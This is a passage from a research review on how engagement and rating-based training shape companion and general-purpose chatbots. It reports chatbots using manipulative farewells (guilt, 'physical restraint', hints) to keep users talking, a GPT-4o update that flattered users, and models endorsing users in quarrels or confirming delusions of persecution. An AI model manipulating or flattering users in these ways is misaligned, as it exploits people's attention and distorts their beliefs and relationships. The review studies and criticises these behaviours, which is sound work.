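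On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. No replies on Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, used any.

The most common tactic, used in 34 per cent of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21 per cent), pressed the user to answer a question (20 per cent), hinted at something they would miss (16 per cent) or described physically holding them back (13 per cent). In 3 per cent, the chatbot ignored the user's goodbye.

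Chai's low rate makes it harder to blame these farewells on the 2023 reward model, though the company may have changed its methods since then, or its characters may differ from those on other apps. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the tactics come from training for engagement, from developers' instructions or from an unintended effect of the training text, which may include novels with clingy lovers.

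To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, with the neutral one made plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The last column shows their ratings on a 100-point scale.

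| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim that leaving will hurt | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The most effective reply added about 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation. The paper describes this as up to 14 times more engagement, a large ratio because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The effect was just as strong after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a bond between the user and the chatbot.

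Curiosity explained the extra time when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say. Anger led people to write more messages but not to stay longer, and enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and some reassured the chatbot.

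One weakness of the experiment is that it compared "I want to say one more thing", which practically requires a reply, with "take care", which ends the exchange. It didn't test a friendly question about the user's weekend, which might also have kept people for a minute. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave.

In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, people rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but only three made them significantly more inclined to stop using the app. The hint of something more to say, which prolonged conversations the most, was not one of the three. A company that watched retention would therefore have a reason to remove the possessive replies and keep the hints. The study did not measure trust directly, and it recorded only intentions, so whether real users leave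 over such replies is unknown.

### Trials of loneliness and attachment

Companions do seem to comfort people at the time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study involving some of the same researchers, participants felt less lonely after a conversation with a chatbot than before it. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this mainly to feeling heard. But a change measured over a single conversation can't show whether someone will be less lonely a month later.

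Longer trials have found little lasting benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so it rules out only fairly large benefits and harms. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This suggests that companions are not habit-forming for everyone who tries them, though people who seek one out may react differently from people assigned to one.

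In a larger trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

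These results are less clear-cut than the random assignment suggests, because the researchers adjusted them for how long people talked. The assigned version affected how long people talked, as text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2. If longer use is harmful, the adjustment removes from the results part of the harm that the expressive voice caused. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain this.

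### Wanting more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out again). The two usually go together, but in addiction they can separate, so that a person pursues something she no longer enjoys much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendly chatbot could begin to separate liking from wanting in ordinary users.

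The researchers adjusted the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations. Multiplying the list by a larger number made the chatbot warmer and more inclined to joke, confide and claim feelings, while a negative number made it cold and formal. They created five versions, with multipliers from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned them to 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

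In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Sadness about conversations ending was on average 6 points higher with the warm versions. It grew in all groups over the month, and it grew faster with warmer chatbots. People who had talked to a warm version also expressed more interest in seeking AI companionship in future.

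Using a warm chatbot for four weeks had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. The estimated effect on emotional health was almost exactly zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial could have detected much smaller effects than the Replika study. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

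The changes over time were modest. The appeal of the warm versions fell by about 3 points over 20 sessions. Sadness about endings rose mainly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and such sadness is not the same as craving. Because the schedule fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, the trial could not show whether anyone would have kept returning to one they enjoyed less.

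Kirk and colleagues found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23 per cent of participants. Chance fluctuations in ratings would produce this pattern in some people anyway, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The combination of warm chatbots and emotional topics, which is closest to how people use companions, added one more for every 11.

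Attachment was strongest at a setting of about +0.5 and weaker at +1, where the chatbot's displays of feeling seemed to put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical general-purpose model released in 2025 was at about +0.3. A company that adjusted friendliness to make the best first impression could therefore unintentionally end up close to the setting that makes people most attached.

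### Heavy users, and people who stop

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who talked less, even after adjustment for how they had started. But the researchers did not assign the length of conversations, so the trial cannot establish whether longer use caused these differences. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more for that reason.

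Surveys of companion users also make it hard to separate the effects of the apps from the reasons people use them. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. They also tended to have fewer close friends and relatives, which could explain both their use and their lower well-being. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, which would be hard to explain if time on the app were itself the problem.

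Following people over time gives slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) tracked Character.AI users for about a year and links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The study corrected for this statistically, but this can't recover the answers of people who left because they were doing very well or very badly.

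An experiment can avoid the problem by taking chatbots away from people who already use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 AI services. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Among the 442 who answered another survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

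Of these participants, 84 per cent used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so they were not typical companion users. Some of the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to the chatbot. A chatbot may therefore replace human contact without offering friendship, because it is the easiest place to get an answer. The effect might be larger for companion apps because they replace conversation itself, or smaller because their users may have fewer people to turn to.

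The participants knew they were giving up AI and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported an improvement because they expected one. They had also agreed to stop for $40 a week, which excludes anyone who couldn't bear to. Even so, this is better evidence that chatbots displace human contact than any survey of heavy users. None of the studies described here is an equivalent trial with Replika or Character.AI users. Such a trial would need care, because some users rely on the app in a crisis.

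### Endings, reminders and limits

The easiest change is an honest ending, in which the chatbot accepts a goodbye without adding a question, plea or hint. Flourish already does this. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, most people who received a neutral farewell of this kind left within seconds. An honest ending need not be cold. When Kirk and colleagues let participants say a last goodbye to their chatbot, 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

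Regulators could cheaply check how apps respond to goodbyes by repeating the audit with scripted users. A rule against guilt and threats would also have to cover hints that the chatbot has more to say, which are the most effective tactic. A company that trains on continued conversation, as Chai did, could exclude everything after a goodbye from its training data, which would stop the reward model from penalizing good farewells. But most conversations contain no goodbye, and this change would not address replies that make people put off saying one.

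California's SB 243, passed in 2025, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. It took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to:

- tell users that they are talking to software, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

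An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging greater use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. The law therefore regulates what chatbots disclose and how they handle a crisis, but leaves companies free to train them for longer conversations. New York has a similar law, which requires chatbots to remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human.

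A three-hour reminder would reach few people like those in the trials. The heaviest user in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The rule may suit devoted users of companion apps, who may talk for far longer, but none of the trials here tested such a reminder. The evidence from feeds is mixed. In the model of users who watch more than they want, breaks help only if the content is moreish enough, and the bedtime videos on a Chinese service increased late-night use. A companion character that announces a break can also say how much it will miss the user, so the notice would be safer if it came from the app, outside the conversation.

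US federal and European rules on manipulation may also apply. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewells they found fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, designs that undermine users' choices, and come close to what the EU's AI Act prohibits. But the EU ban requires significant harm, which would be hard to show from a minute and a half of unwanted conversation unless it happened every night.

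The evidence for daily limits is better, at least on phones, where people who could set their own limits cut their use by about 16 per cent. Companion users might object more strongly to a limit imposed by a company. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay from its chatbots. A limit that users set in advance, with a warning a few minutes beforehand, would be less likely to feel like losing someone.

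Companies could also make the chatbot less warm by default. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold versions as helpful as the warm ones and liked them more as the weeks passed. But the participants had not chosen a chatbot for its affection, and people who pay for a romantic chatbot would probably turn the warmth back up.

To find out which of these designs protect users, a company would have to measure how users fare away from the app. It could randomly assign half its new adult users to a version with honest endings and self-set limits, then ask both groups after three months how many people they had seen in the past week, how lonely they felt and whether they were glad they had used the app. Retention isn't an adequate substitute for these measures, because a user who has stopped seeing her friends may still return to the app every evening.

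Contact with other people is also an imperfect measure. A housebound user may have nobody to visit, and one who has just left a violent partner may be better off seeing fewer people for a while. Comparing averages between random groups therefore makes more sense than scoring each user. A voluntary survey would also intrude less than having the chatbot ask users about their friends, because people readily confide in these systems. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, well above every other measure of attachment.

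## General-purpose chatbots: user ratings, flattery and effort avoided

People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to write code, finish homework, draft difficult messages and talk through quarrels. Chai trained its companion chatbots on how long people kept writing, but the companies behind general-purpose chatbots also use people's ratings of the replies, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike clicks, these ratings are stated preferences, but they can still be a poor guide to a reply's value because users usually give them moments after reading it, before they have sent the message, sat the exam or spoken to the friend they quarrelled with.

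### How ratings change a chatbot

A company first trains a language model on a large body of text, then adjusts it to give replies that people find useful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. The company collects human judgements of replies and trains a preference model, which is a reward model like Chai's, to predict them. The chatbot then replies to sample requests, the preference model scores the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Companies now also train on other material, such as AI-written examples based on a set of principles, but human feedback is still central.

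Training on user ratings changes the chatbot itself, whereas a feed reorders posts without changing them. If the users who give ratings prefer flattery, all users may get more of it.

Suppose a user asks whether her plan to open a café is sound. One reply praises the plan, and another points out that she forgot to budget for rent. The second is more useful, but she may not appreciate it until months later. A student who asks for the solution to an equation may also give a thumbs-up to the finished answer and a thumbs-down to a reply that asks what she has tried. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge replies to make the replies seem better without improving them.

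Ratings work well when users can check a reply quickly. A programmer will press thumbs-down if the chatbot's code crashes, and she will usually be right. Ratings are less reliable for advice, because it can be hard for users to tell at first whether a pleasant reply is also a good one.

Flattery is not the same as low effort, since a flattering reply can be long and tiring to read. But agreeing with a user saves her the work of reconsidering her opinion, just as giving her a finished answer saves her the work of finding it. Either reply can earn a high rating because it spares her that work, even though the work might have done her good.

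### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Each signal has its own weight, much like each predicted action in a feed's value function. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

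In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the candid reply has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.95. If the weight rises to 1, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.3, although the candid reply still scores higher on the main signal.

OpenAI's two accounts differ in emphasis. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the later one, it described the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and called this an early assessment. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the test results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs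 data.

Before the release, OpenAI had run three kinds of test that bear on the failure:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests for deciding on a release specifically measured sycophancy.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version.
- Expert testers talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

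OpenAI trusted the user trial over the testers. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had rewarded, so a version that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to do well. Facebook's launch tests failed in a similar way when they favoured clickbait, but in OpenAI's case even a longer trial with the same measures might not have revealed the problem.

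By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned an extra round of testing with volunteers. In its first account, it had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and let people choose between several default personalities. Choosing a personality in advance takes more thought than rating a reply, but some people would still choose one that flatters them.

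### "Done what you came for"

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product was often a sign of success. OpenAI also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and took their return as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

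OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain how. It added reminders during long sessions to take a break. It also planned to make ChatGPT help users think through personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of deciding for them. More than 90 physicians had helped it write criteria for judging whole conversations, which can reveal problems that no single reply shows.

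These aims are better than maximising messages, but both measures are incomplete. As with feeds, people may return out of habit or dependence. A student who wanted a finished essay and got one has done what she came for, even if her teacher set the essay to teach her to write.

### Agreement in a quarrel

The best experiments on flattery concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was on average 48 per cent higher, apparently meaning percentage points. These rates cover only replies that clearly took a side, typically about 900 per model. The human advice came from newspaper-style columnists and popular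 Reddit comments, and may be blunter than a friend's.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models' verdicts favoured the writer in 51 per cent of them, but there were only two possible verdicts, so choosing at random would have given about 50 per cent. Because the test included no posts in which the writer was in the right, it can't separate flattery from poor judgement. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

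Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the person had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on a scale from 1 to 7 after agreement than after criticism.

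| Experiment | Participants | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's behaviour. Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. About 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50 per cent after agreement. A friendly tone did not significantly change these judgements, and neither did telling people the reply came from an AI.

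People still preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live chat, they rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some called it fair or objective. Training a chatbot on these ratings would therefore make it more agreeable, and its users might not recognise the agreement as flattery.

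The main limitation is that neither chatbot was neutral. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. So the experiments can't show whether agreement made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. The ratings have the same problem, because people may have disliked the critical chatbot more than they liked the agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

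It is also unclear who was right in the conflicts people discussed in the live chats. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, and excluded 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, mainly because those people recalled nothing similar enough to the examples. Some of those who remained may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot was the one that misled them. The imagined dilemmas have clearer answers but lower stakes. None of the experiments tracked whether people apologised in real life or what happened to the relationship.

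A better comparison would include a chatbot that asks how the other person saw the quarrel before giving an opinion. In the experiments, the agreeing replies mentioned the other person and their perspective significantly less often. A reply that brought up that perspective could help someone reconsider without telling her she was wrong.

### High ratings for advice that may mislead

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used AI models to classify the conversations so that no person had to read them. They looked for three risks, which they called "disempowerment potential": that the user would come to believe something false, let Claude make her moral judgements, or let it take decisions that should reflect her own values.

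Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

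False beliefs usually arose because Claude agreed with what the user already thought, not because it made something up. In some severe cases, it confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance or persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

The classifications are approximate. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe ones. The first screening step also missed roughly a tenth of the conversations the researchers wanted to find.

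In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but differences in subject matter could produce the same pattern. Suppose users rate 500 conversations about relationships and 500 about code, giving a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. If 40 of the relationship conversations and five of the coding ones are risky, and risk has no effect on ratings within either subject, 78 per cent of the risky conversations still get a thumbs-up, compared with 70 per cent overall. Comparing conversations within each subject would avoid this problem.

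Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that a company might use in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored riskier ones higher. The researchers note that people may also have a lasting wish to defer to an adviser, in which case high ratings would not always be momentary mistakes.

The timing of a rating matters most when the reply leads to an action. Some users who sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude regretted it immediately, saying the words did not sound like them. Asking users about the reply the next day could capture this regret, which came too late to affect a thumbs-up on the draft.

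Asking users for their opinion later would not solve the problem for everyone. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. This is probably an underestimate, because people don't always tell a chatbot what they did next. Most of these users still held the belief at the end of the conversation. Someone who now believes that her neighbours are spying on her may say a month later that the chatbot helped her see the truth. A user's considered opinion is therefore a poor measure of value if the chatbot has distorted the beliefs behind it. Researchers would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether she has lost money or cut off her friends.

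### Finished answers and what students learn

Chatbots can earn good ratings without benefiting users, for example by flattering them or by doing work they needed to do themselves. School mathematics is a good subject for testing whether chatbots do too much of the work, because an exam taken without the chatbot shows what students have learned.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that gave hints, using students' scores in practice and in a later exam taken without help. Denton and colleagues cite the study as evidence that chatbots can harm learning when nothing in their design supports the student's own work.

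The two scores matter because they can point in opposite directions. The figures below are invented and are not results from the trial.

| | Chatbot that gives answers | Chatbot that gives hints |
|---|---|---|
| Practice problems solved, out of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Time taken | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Students giving a thumbs-up | 90% | 60% |
| Problems solved alone a week later, out of 10 | 4 | 6 |

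A company that looked at ratings, speed or practice scores would choose the chatbot that gives answers. Only the last row shows that the extra 20 minutes were useful. Asking students how much they had learned might not help, because relying on AI can give people a false sense of competence, as Denton and colleagues note.

Denton and colleagues cite *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) and *How AI impacts skill formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) as evidence that AI help can weaken independent work. But they also report that tutoring software improved learning before generative AI existed, and they cite a World Bank study in Nigeria among the early signs that generative AI can do so too. The design of the tool matters more than whether a student uses AI at all. A hint, for example, can save her an hour of being stuck and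 still leave her to do the step she learns from.

Even a good tutor can reduce the effort a student needs to make to learn. A chatbot can safely do the arithmetic for a student who is learning to solve equations, but not for one who is learning arithmetic. A rule against chatbots ever giving complete answers would therefore be too crude, and it would annoy the many people who ask for a complete answer because they need it.

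### When saved effort is a loss

Most tools are meant to save effort, as a washing machine does, and people don't usually see that as a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can't navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. She has lost a skill, but they don't think she has lost any control over her life.

The objection is right about effort that doesn't benefit the user. A small-business owner who needs a spreadsheet formula once a year gains little by learning to write it. If she asks for the formula and the chatbot gives her a lesson instead, it wastes her time. People also have limited attention, and they can spend an hour saved on a form with a child or on a harder problem.

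Avoiding effort is a loss when the effort itself produces the benefit. A language student needs practice forming sentences, which a perfect translation doesn't provide. Someone writing to her brother after a quarrel may work out what she feels by trying to put it into words. A chatbot can write her a better letter, but it may not be the one she would have wanted to send.

Effort can also have value later, when the user has to check the tool's output. Denton and colleagues point out that people need expertise to notice bad AI output, but relying on AI may weaken that expertise. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive at first but gradually lost skill. Unlike a driver whose navigation fails, a doctor who no longer recognises a wrong treatment plan may not realise that she needs help.

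A chatbot often can't tell these cases apart from the request alone. The same equation could come from a pupil, her teacher or an engineer. It would help to ask once about the user's purpose, or to let a student choose hints instead of answers for a whole course before it begins. Like people who set limits on their phones, she would be choosing in advance, before homework is due, when a quick answer is less tempting. She would still need a way to change her mind, since the hints may not suit her.

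### Training on later outcomes

Denton and colleagues call the reliance on immediate ratings "alignment myopia", where alignment means making a system act in line with people's intentions or values. They propose that developers also train and test chatbots on how whole conversations unfold, and on what happens to users over days, months and years. They look at thinking skills, relationships, emotional health, and people's sense of identity and control.

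Replacing ratings with rules doesn't meet this demand by itself. Some companies train a chatbot to follow written principles, but they still mostly judge its replies one at a time. Giving a student one answer can be harmless, but giving a thousand over a school year may not be. Denton and colleagues also warn against treating retention as long-term value, as some feeds do.

The paper proposes a direction for research but doesn't test a method. It acknowledges that diaries and surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and that a chatbot is only one of many influences on a person's life. Chatbots can also change during a long study. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a 12-month study of one version would finish long after the company had replaced it.

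A company could avoid some of this delay by studying a type of behaviour. It could randomly give half of a group of adult learners hints first and the other half full answers, then test everyone without help three months later. If the hints group scored higher, the company could apply the finding to later versions and repeat the test occasionally. It could also search the early conversations for signs that predicted the later scores, such as a learner correcting her own mistake, as Spotify used early listening to predict what people would do over 60 days. Training directly on such a sign would be risky, because the chatbot might learn to produce easy mistakes for learners to correct.

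Someone also has to decide which outcomes count. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are measuring, over what period and by whose values, rather than impose one idea of a good life. Choosing outcomes is easiest when the user has named a goal, such as passing an exam. It is much harder when a user asks whether to leave her husband, because three months later neither a calmer home nor a divorce would show that the advice was good.
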